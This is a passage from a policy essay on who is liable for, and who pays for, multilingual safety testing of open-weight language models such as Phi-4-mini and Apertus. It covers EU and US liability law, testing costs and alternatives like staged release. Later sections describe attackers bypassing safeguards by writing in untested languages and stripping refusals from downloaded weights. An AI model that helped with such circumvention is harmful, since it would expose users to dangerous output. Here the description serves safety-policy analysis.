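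The European Union now treats software as a product, however the maker supplies it, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The Belgian firm is therefore the obvious party to sue. It can't use a contract or a disclaimer to avoid liability to an injured person. If it warned patients not to rely on the chatbot for doses, a court would consider the warning, but the warning wouldn't make a defective chatbot safe.

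The American company might be liable too. As heise's *Software providers beware* points out, a company whose software becomes part of a product can be liable as a component maker, alongside the maker of the finished product. The American company would have two main defences.

The EU's product liability directive excludes free and open-source software if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. If this exempts a model's developer, the firm that builds the model into a product can still be liable for the model's faults.

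Deciding what counts as commercial is difficult. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts. The Swiss public institutions behind Apertus probably have a good claim to the exclusion. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service has a weaker claim. The scope of the exclusion is under debate, heise reports.

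The other defence is that the defect came from the design of the finished product. The American company could argue that its model was a reasonable general-purpose component and that the firm created the danger by using it for medical advice in Swahili. The mother could reply that the model's faults in Swahili existed before the firm modified it. A court would want to know how the original model answered the same question, so the firm should keep a copy of the original and test both versions.

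The mother might first have to show that bad advice can be a product defect at all. The directive doesn't treat information as a product. In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old rules, the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

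The firm could argue that its chatbot's wrong dose is the same kind of mistake. The mother could reply that a newspaper prints what somebody wrote, while the chatbot's software produced the dose itself. If the software is a product meant to answer health questions, a dangerous answer looks like a malfunction. Her argument seems better, but a court could disagree.

The directive also covers some online platforms, mainly those that appear to be selling a product themselves. A site that offers a free model under the developer's name would probably not be liable. The clinic would probably not be liable either, unless it sold the chatbot under its own name or changed it substantially. But the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) does not affect claims under contracts or national negligence law, so the mother could still sue the clinic for negligence.

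The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such negligence claims easier, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in late October that lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back.

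### The same case in California

If the clinic were in Los Angeles, the mother would mostly rely on state law. To prove negligence, she would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes explain this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which skipping a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a Swahili test would have cost the firm $5,000 and removed a 2% chance of a $1 million injury. The expected loss is $20,000, four times the cost of the test, so the firm should have run it.

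The upstream developer can be much less certain that a test is worth its cost. It doesn't know which of hundreds of languages people will use for medical advice, so it might pay for many tests that prevent no harm. But one good Swahili test could protect the users of every Swahili product built on the model. A court would probably find it easier to blame the developer for not testing a language it had listed as supported.

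American product-liability law is also starting to reach chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been using the company's chatbot app, killed himself. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker. The mother had alleged that Google took a substantial part in building its models into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so these claims never went to trial.

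An open-weight developer is usually in a better legal position than Google was in that case. The American company never worked with the firm and may not know it exists. If it had helped the firm adapt the model to Swahili, it would have been more exposed to liability. This unfortunately gives developers a reason to avoid working with the people who need help with testing.

Bad advice raises the same difficulty in the United States as in Europe. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents, but suggested that it might apply to software that fails to do its job.

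California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) wouldn't help the mother much. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 900 times the estimate for Phi-4-mini. The law is mainly about catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It requires developers to publish the languages a new model supports, but not those in which they tested its safety.

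The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Microsoft isn't on this list. Even for the six companies, an auditor might check only whether a company followed its own testing plan, which won't help Swahili speakers if the plan leaves out Swahili.

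The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who has to act | What it requires about languages |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Upstream developer | No test in particular languages |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Red-teaming, but not in particular languages |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Usually the firm that sells the system | Tests that suit the intended purpose, so in practice the language of use |
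| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers | No testing duty, but liability if the product is defective |
| California's law | Developers of very large models | A list of supported languages |
| White House accord | Six companies | No language tests among the reported commitments |

The closest thing to a duty to test in Swahili therefore falls on the Belgian firm, and only if its chatbot is high-risk.

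### How responsibility thins out along the chain

Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a computer system, it can be hard to find anyone who is clearly to blame for the harm it causes. In the Brussels case, nobody tested the model in Swahili, and each party has an excuse that is at least partly true. The developer gave a warning, the host only stored a file, the firm relied on a well-known model, and the clinic relied on the firm.

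Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, add that organisations often can't see far along their own chain. They call this limit the "accountability horizon". The American company can't see the clinic, and the clinic may not even know which model is inside the chatbot it bought. This makes the accident harder to prevent. It also makes it harder to investigate, because the mother first has to find out whom to sue.

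The people who build AI systems don't always think that preventing harm is their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often felt that addressing the questions in ethics guidelines was outside their power, skills or responsibility, and they tended to leave that work to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

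These interviews show how engineers think about responsibility, and they suggest why a general warning in a model card may achieve little. Someone who reads that adopters should test for safety can easily assume that another adopter has done it or that the customer will. The interviews don't show how often this thinking leads to harm.

The usual reply is that whoever is closest to the use should be responsible. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Here that is probably the firm. It knew the language, the patients and the purpose, and it could have shown the paracetamol leaflet instead of a dose generated by the model. If courts make firms like this pay damages, other firms will have a good reason to test.

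This argument is strong for wrong doses in Swahili, but it depends on the firm having enough information and money. The firm can't inspect the original training data, and the developer may know of faults that would take the firm months to find. The developer could easily tell the firm about them, but the open-source exemption removes the duty to do so. If the firm has two employees and no insurance, the mother may win her case and still not get paid.

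The argument doesn't work at all when no firm or clinic deploys the model. Someone who runs the raw model at home and asks it about paracetamol is both the party closest to the use and the one who gets hurt. They would have to sue the upstream developer, who would point to the warning in the model card.

Most Swahili speakers would also have less legal protection than the family in Brussels. The Tanzanian charity's patients would normally depend on Tanzanian law, and the EU's directive wouldn't cover an app that was never on sale in the EU. The patients could try to sue Microsoft in an American court, but few could afford to, and they would have to explain why Microsoft should pay for a failure in a language it never claimed to support.

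## Arguments over leaving the testing to users

Even where the law doesn't require an upstream developer to test a model in a particular language, leaving the testing to users may be unfair or unwise. But there are also good arguments for delegating it, some of them made by people who organise multilingual tests.

### The case for delegation

Nobody could do all the testing. People speak more than 7,000 languages. As an illustration, suppose a tester uses 435 prompts per language, as in the charity's test plan, and spends ten minutes writing, running and judging each one. That comes to 72.5 hours per language, so testing one model in 7,000 languages would take one person about 244 years of full-time work. The developer would have to start again with the next version. The developer also couldn't list every use in advance, since many of the products don't exist when it releases the model.

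IMDA, the government agency behind the Singapore challenge, writes that it is "not possible for any one party" to test across the world's languages and cultures. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that no programme can cover them all in depth. But IMDA concludes that testers in different countries should share a method so that they can rely on each other's results. Dividing up the work this way takes much more organisation than adding a sentence to a model card that leaves testing to users.

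Adopters may also be better at the testing. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so a translated Western health test could miss the questions Indian patients ask. They describe a test suite called Samiksha, which Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built with Indian community health workers, who knew which terms patients use and how long they like answers to be.

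Legitimacy is also at issue, since an American company probably shouldn't decide on its own what counts as an insult in Turkey. To address this objection, Lucas and colleagues propose common standards only for harms that people recognise everywhere, such as instructions for weapons. Communities would define local harms, such as caste-based slurs, for themselves.

*Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cohere paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each one "global" or "local". Training on the local harms also made models better at avoiding the global ones.

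These examples show that local people should help write the tests, but not that they should have to pay for them, since Microsoft and Cohere both found ways to use local knowledge while staying involved. An overdose of paracetamol is dangerous in every culture, so respect for local values is no reason to leave testing for wrong doses to the adopter.

A better argument is that adopters have to test anyway. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless examples changed safety by amounts that depended on the model and the language of the examples, and that small models changed most. It recommends that people who fine-tune and deploy models test them in several languages. The Tanzanian charity would therefore need its own test even if Microsoft had tested Phi-4-mini thoroughly in Swahili. Microsoft's results would still help, because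 without them the charity would also have to test the original model to find out whether fine-tuning caused a fault.

Finally, demanding full coverage could stop small developers from releasing multilingual models. The Swiss team behind Apertus ran its multilingual safety benchmark on the first version in 12 languages, less than 1% of the 1,811 in the training data, and *Apertus* acknowledges that this falls short. Testing the other 1,799 languages at 72.5 hours each would take about 130,000 hours. If the team had needed to do this before release, it would probably have dropped most of the languages. Romansh speakers would then have lost a model that translates their language better than Llama 3.3 70B does.

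Private developers can afford fewer extra costs than their size might suggest. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some companies making open-weight models struggle to raise money because investors doubt the business case for giving the weights away.

This is a convincing case against requiring tests in every language, but Lucas et al. and the Frontier Model Forum propose much less than that. The impossibility of testing 7,000 languages also doesn't explain why Microsoft reports no red-teaming in 15 of the 23 languages it chose to support.

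### Money, computing power and training data

Delegation often leaves testing to the people with the fewest resources for it. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer et al., 2025) reports that even evaluating existing models greatly strains resources in parts of Africa and Southeast Asia. Speakers of languages with little available text also tend to have little access to computing power, a combination researchers call the "low-resource double-bind".

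Cohere's volunteer project Aya, which collected data in 101 languages, ran into more basic difficulties. Power cuts ended some volunteers' video calls early. The Burmese group started with 35 motivated people, but contributions stopped suddenly when civil war broke out in Myanmar. A developer that relies on volunteers may have the most trouble keeping them in the places with the fewest tests.

However, computing power is less of an obstacle to testing a model than to training one. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Its researchers used hosted services for two of the open-weight models and ran two others on an A100, a processor made for AI work. Microsoft used 512 A100s for 21 days to train Phi-4-mini.

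A useful test can also be small. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B on 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 out of 375 in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Each of those languages had five to eight unsafe answers, so the test could show a gap between English and the others but not which language was worst.

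Results for the same model show why cheap tests aren't enough. Its harmful-response rate in Swahili was 10.7% in this test, compared with 16.8% and 45% in the earlier ones. A charity with a good set of prompts and a laptop could easily get any of these results, which is a strong reason for IMDA's shared method.

Shared tools could save adopters some of the work. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a Columbia University and Mozilla meeting on openness and safety, maps the available tools and advises developers to consult safety benchmarks when they choose a model. It adds that the safety of the underlying model "remains crucial". The advice to consult benchmarks is least useful to adopters whose language no benchmark covers.

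The objection that outside testers can't see the training data is easier to answer. A tester can observe whether a model gives a wrong dose without knowing what it was trained on. But with the data, the tester would know where to look first, and Microsoft could check whether its safety training included Turkish far more easily than an outsider could infer it from thousands of answers. Developers could remove much of this disadvantage by publishing which languages their safety training covered, even if they kept the data private.

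Adopters' main shortage, then, is money to pay people who know both the language and the subject. Automation reduces that cost without removing it. Neuwinger and colleagues produced a test of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, which makes it harder for a large developer to call broad testing impractical. But they got human experts to check samples in only 11 languages, with 15 sets of ratings in all.

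Their results also provide little evidence about whether an AI model can replace local knowledge. Seven of the eight models they compared gave harmful answers less often to requests with AI-written local details than to the plain translations, though the difference ranged from slight to large. Local details may make most models less likely to give harmful answers, or the details that one AI model generates may be those that other models already recognise. People living in a country might choose very different details.

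### Work done ten times, or never

When every adopter tests separately, much of the work is duplicated. An illustrative estimate for Phi-4-mini starts from the same 72.5 hours per language, at ten minutes a prompt:

- The 15 supported languages without reported red-teaming take about 1,090 hours, roughly six months of full-time work for one person.
- If ten firms each test all 15, they spend about 10,900 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

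The real figures could be higher, since this estimate assumes only one person judges each answer, or lower, since few firms need all 15 languages.

Some of the repetition is necessary, because each firm has its own fine-tuned model and its own product and so has to collect and judge its own answers. But the firms could share the prompts. Suppose writing a prompt and checking the wording takes six of the ten minutes, and running it and judging the answer takes four. Writing the prompts once would take about 650 hours, and ten rounds of running them and judging the answers would take 4,350. The total of about 5,000 hours is less than half the original time.

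Delegation does not bring about this sharing. A firm that has paid for a good Turkish test may prefer to keep it private, particularly if its rivals sell to the same customers. It may also worry about publishing its model's failures.

The opposite problem, that some languages go untested, is worse. Ten firms might all test Korean, where they have paying customers, while nobody tests Hungarian. Since adopters don't have to report what they tested, neither Microsoft nor anyone else would know which languages had been covered. A language with few paying customers can still have many users, some of whom will ask about medicines. This weakens a reply that supporters of delegation could make, that firms are right to test where the users are, although that reasoning makes sense for a product with customers.

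### People with no deployer behind them

People who run the raw model at home have no downstream developer to test it for them, and there will probably be more such people as models get smaller and better. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models already fit on a personal device.

Running an open-weight model used to take some skill, but today users need only install a ready-made program. The possible reply that users know what they are doing is therefore less plausible than it was.

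The makers of programs that run models on a laptop could take over part of the deployer's role. Their programs could recognise the language of a message and show a warning if the upstream developer hadn't tested the model in that language. This would take little work, but the programs would need a machine-readable list of tested languages. The upstream developer is the obvious one to supply it, because only the upstream developer has both a reason to know about gaps in testing that could harm these users and a chance to fix them before the download.

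### Who gains and who pays

A developer gains users by supporting a language but can leave others much of the cost of making the model safe in it. Lucas and colleagues expect teams to "rationally underinvest in the long tail" of smaller languages unless multilingual safety becomes a core requirement. People who use these languages may also pay more, because models split some scripts into many more tokens and hosted services often charge by the token. Lucas and colleagues cite a difference of up to 5.6 times.

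Developers can answer that they give the weights away and adopters make money from them, so it seems fair for a company that sells a Turkish chatbot to pay to test it in Turkish. This argument is much weaker for the charity, which makes no money from its app.

Companies can also profit from giving weights away. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) suggest in *Beyond the Binary* that companies may do so to encourage adoption or raise demand for their other products. Microsoft, for instance, also offers Phi-4-mini through its Azure cloud service. The complaint applies much less to Apertus, which comes from publicly funded research.

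Testing may be a small expense for a large company. At the piece rates that Akinode and colleagues paid for their African test, 435 prompts cost about $480 per language, so 15 languages would cost about $7,200. Microsoft's training run used about 258,000 processor-hours, or roughly $516,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, so the test would add about 1.4% to that cost. Testers in Norway or South Korea would charge much more, and repairing the faults would cost extra, but Microsoft could afford even ten times the amount. The expense would be more serious for someone who releases a model from a university office.

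The objection is strong against companies that advertise a long list of supported languages, and weaker against public projects and individuals. It would be reasonable to expect more testing from developers with more resources and broader claims.

### When the user means harm

The arguments so far concern people who use a model in good faith. Deliberate misuse is different, because the attacker chooses the language. Suppose Microsoft fixed every fault in the eight languages it red-teamed, and the charity fixed every fault in Swahili. An attacker could still write in Hebrew, even without knowing the language, by using a program to translate both the request and the answer.

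The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing resistance to attacks in more languages than ordinary use would justify. Adopters can't provide this protection if each tests only the languages its own customers use. An attacker can also download the original weights and avoid every filter adopters have added.

Testing refusals in more languages does not stop a person with their own copy of a model from removing them. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after its release, and that making one takes little money or expertise. An attacker can then make harmful requests in English, without looking for a language in which the model refuses less often. The Apertus team also cited the ability to remove refusals as its reason for leaving resistance to jailbreaks to safeguards in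 the finished product.

Pre-release testing for this attacker should measure what the model can do once its refusals are gone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that because release is irreversible, every precaution taken before it matters more. It cites a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting in which gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both open-weight, performed about as well. The best models scored within five points of a human expert's estimated score.

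These results support OpenAI's view that its release added little to what was already available. They also show a weakness in judging releases by what they add, because each strong model published makes the next one easier to justify. Petropoulos and colleagues call this standard a moving target. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

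Testing capability before release is the right priority for the most dangerous misuse, but language tests are still useful. Many attackers will use someone else's app, where they can't change the weights but can write in any language. If the charity tests only Swahili, a user could get harmful content from its app by writing in Thai. The charity could block other languages, which would be simpler than testing them all, though it would have to allow for patients who mix Swahili with English.

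A model's capabilities can depend on the language. The Frontier Model Forum points out that some technical knowledge exists mainly in non-English sources, so testing in English may underestimate what a model can tell an attacker.

Propaganda is an even clearer case. An attacker who wants to flood a country with false stories needs a model that writes the country's language fluently, and testing in English won't show whether a model can. The Apertus team checked by hand how suitable the first version of its model was for such campaigns in low-resource languages. It found room for improvement but nothing serious enough to delay the release. Adopters couldn't have decided whether to delay it, because they get the model only when it is released, and attackers can get it then too.

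### What could be done instead

The alternatives, which could be used together, mostly move part of the testing back to the model's developers or help adopters share it. The costs below use the same illustrative assumptions as before.

| Approach | Cost | Coverage | Who must act | Tried so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum set of tested languages | 1,450 to 1,810 hours per model for 20 to 25 languages | The same languages for every model, with most left out | Upstream developers, perhaps through a shared standard | Only with each developer's own list |
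| A table of tested and untested languages | A few hours if the developer kept records | No extra tests, but visible gaps | Upstream developers | In part |
| Developer funding for community testers | About $7,200 for 15 languages at low piece rates | Whatever the developer funds | Developers and local groups | Yes, in some projects |
| Shared testing by public institutes | Public money and staff from several countries | Several languages but few models | Governments | Yes, in ten languages |
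| Staged release | Delay, plus controls on early access | Whatever the early testers examine | Upstream developers | Yes, but seldom to test languages |

Lucas and colleagues suggest testing, at a minimum, two languages from each of six levels of available text, with a mix of regions and scripts. This would show how quickly a model's safety declines as text becomes scarcer. The set might not include Swahili, though, and an adopter couldn't simply use the result for another language with a similar amount of text instead.

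The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers test languages in tiers. Developers would test priority languages fully, do basic tests in others and set a minimum standard of safety for low-resource languages. The Forum would choose the priority languages partly by their number of speakers, which is better for protecting users than for measuring a trend.

Both proposals go well beyond today's common tests. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 types of harm but only in English, French and Chinese. Its organisers plan to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. A fixed list would also encourage developers to improve their models in those languages and neglect the others, so its maintainers should change some of the languages from time to time.

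Publishing a table is much cheaper. Microsoft already publishes most of the information that a table of its red-teaming would need, but according to Peppin and colleagues, listing even the supported languages isn't standard practice. They argue that such lists would let governments test a model in the languages its developer claims to support. The table should also include languages that people use with the model without the developer's encouragement. Mistral, for example, claims to support only a handful of languages, but speakers of many others rely on its models.

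The main difficulty is that an accurate table can make a careful developer look worse than one that publishes nothing. Readers know about the 15 languages Microsoft didn't test only because it named the eight it did. Developers would have less reason to withhold this information if a hosting site required the same table from everyone. A table might also help attackers find the languages in which a model is weak, but they can already do that by trying a few, while ordinary users have no easy way to find out.

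The most direct response to the complaint that adopters must test models without funding is to fund that testing. Cohere paid native speakers to write tests for its dataset, and health workers helped shape the tests in the Samiksha project. Neither project set up a lasting arrangement for testing every new model. Bhatia and colleagues say that companies consult outside experts only sporadically, often as an afterthought, and that poor communication and follow-up have damaged trust.

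They also object to letting companies choose their own evaluators. A developer could avoid this by paying into a common fund whose managers choose the testers and publish the results. The developer would lose some control over bad news, which may be why companies are unlikely to do this unprompted.

Public institutes are more independent, and their joint test in ten languages showed that they can work together. Kenya took part, which probably helps explain why Swahili was included. India's national AI programme, IndiaAI, is considering an exercise like Singapore's that would cover Indian languages beyond Hindi. But the joint test covered only two models, and these institutes have other priorities. Özcan and colleagues contrast the British institute's focus on the most advanced AI with Singapore's interest in particular applications. Neither is an obvious choice to test a small model that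 a charity uses in Tanzania.

Governments and companies have at least promised to do more. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes voluntary commitments that leading AI companies endorsed in February 2026. Bhatia and colleagues interpret one of them as a clear but non-binding requirement for developers to test their models in several languages. The wording in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* sounds weaker, because it describes organisations and governments collaborating on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages. A company could do that without testing its own next model in any of those languages.

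Staged release would give testers time before the weights can no longer be recalled. Özcan and colleagues propose it mainly for the most capable models. Approved researchers could download a risky model, while others could use it in a controlled environment without access to the weights. The UK Biobank and other medical databases already vet researchers this way. Developers would pay for the checks and monitoring, and some models might never reach the public.

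Parts of this have precedents. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version, and in July 2025 it delayed gpt-oss to run more safety tests. The Apertus team gave version 1.5 to outside organisations a month before its release. But restricted access can fail. Meta limited its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone leaked the weights about a week later.

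A leak would defeat the purpose of withholding a model that could help make a weapon, but it would matter much less if the developer were only waiting for speakers of 15 languages to check a model's medical advice. Giving paid testers a month of early access to a model like Phi-4-mini would therefore be fairly cheap and low-risk, and everyone who downloaded the model afterwards would get the corrections.
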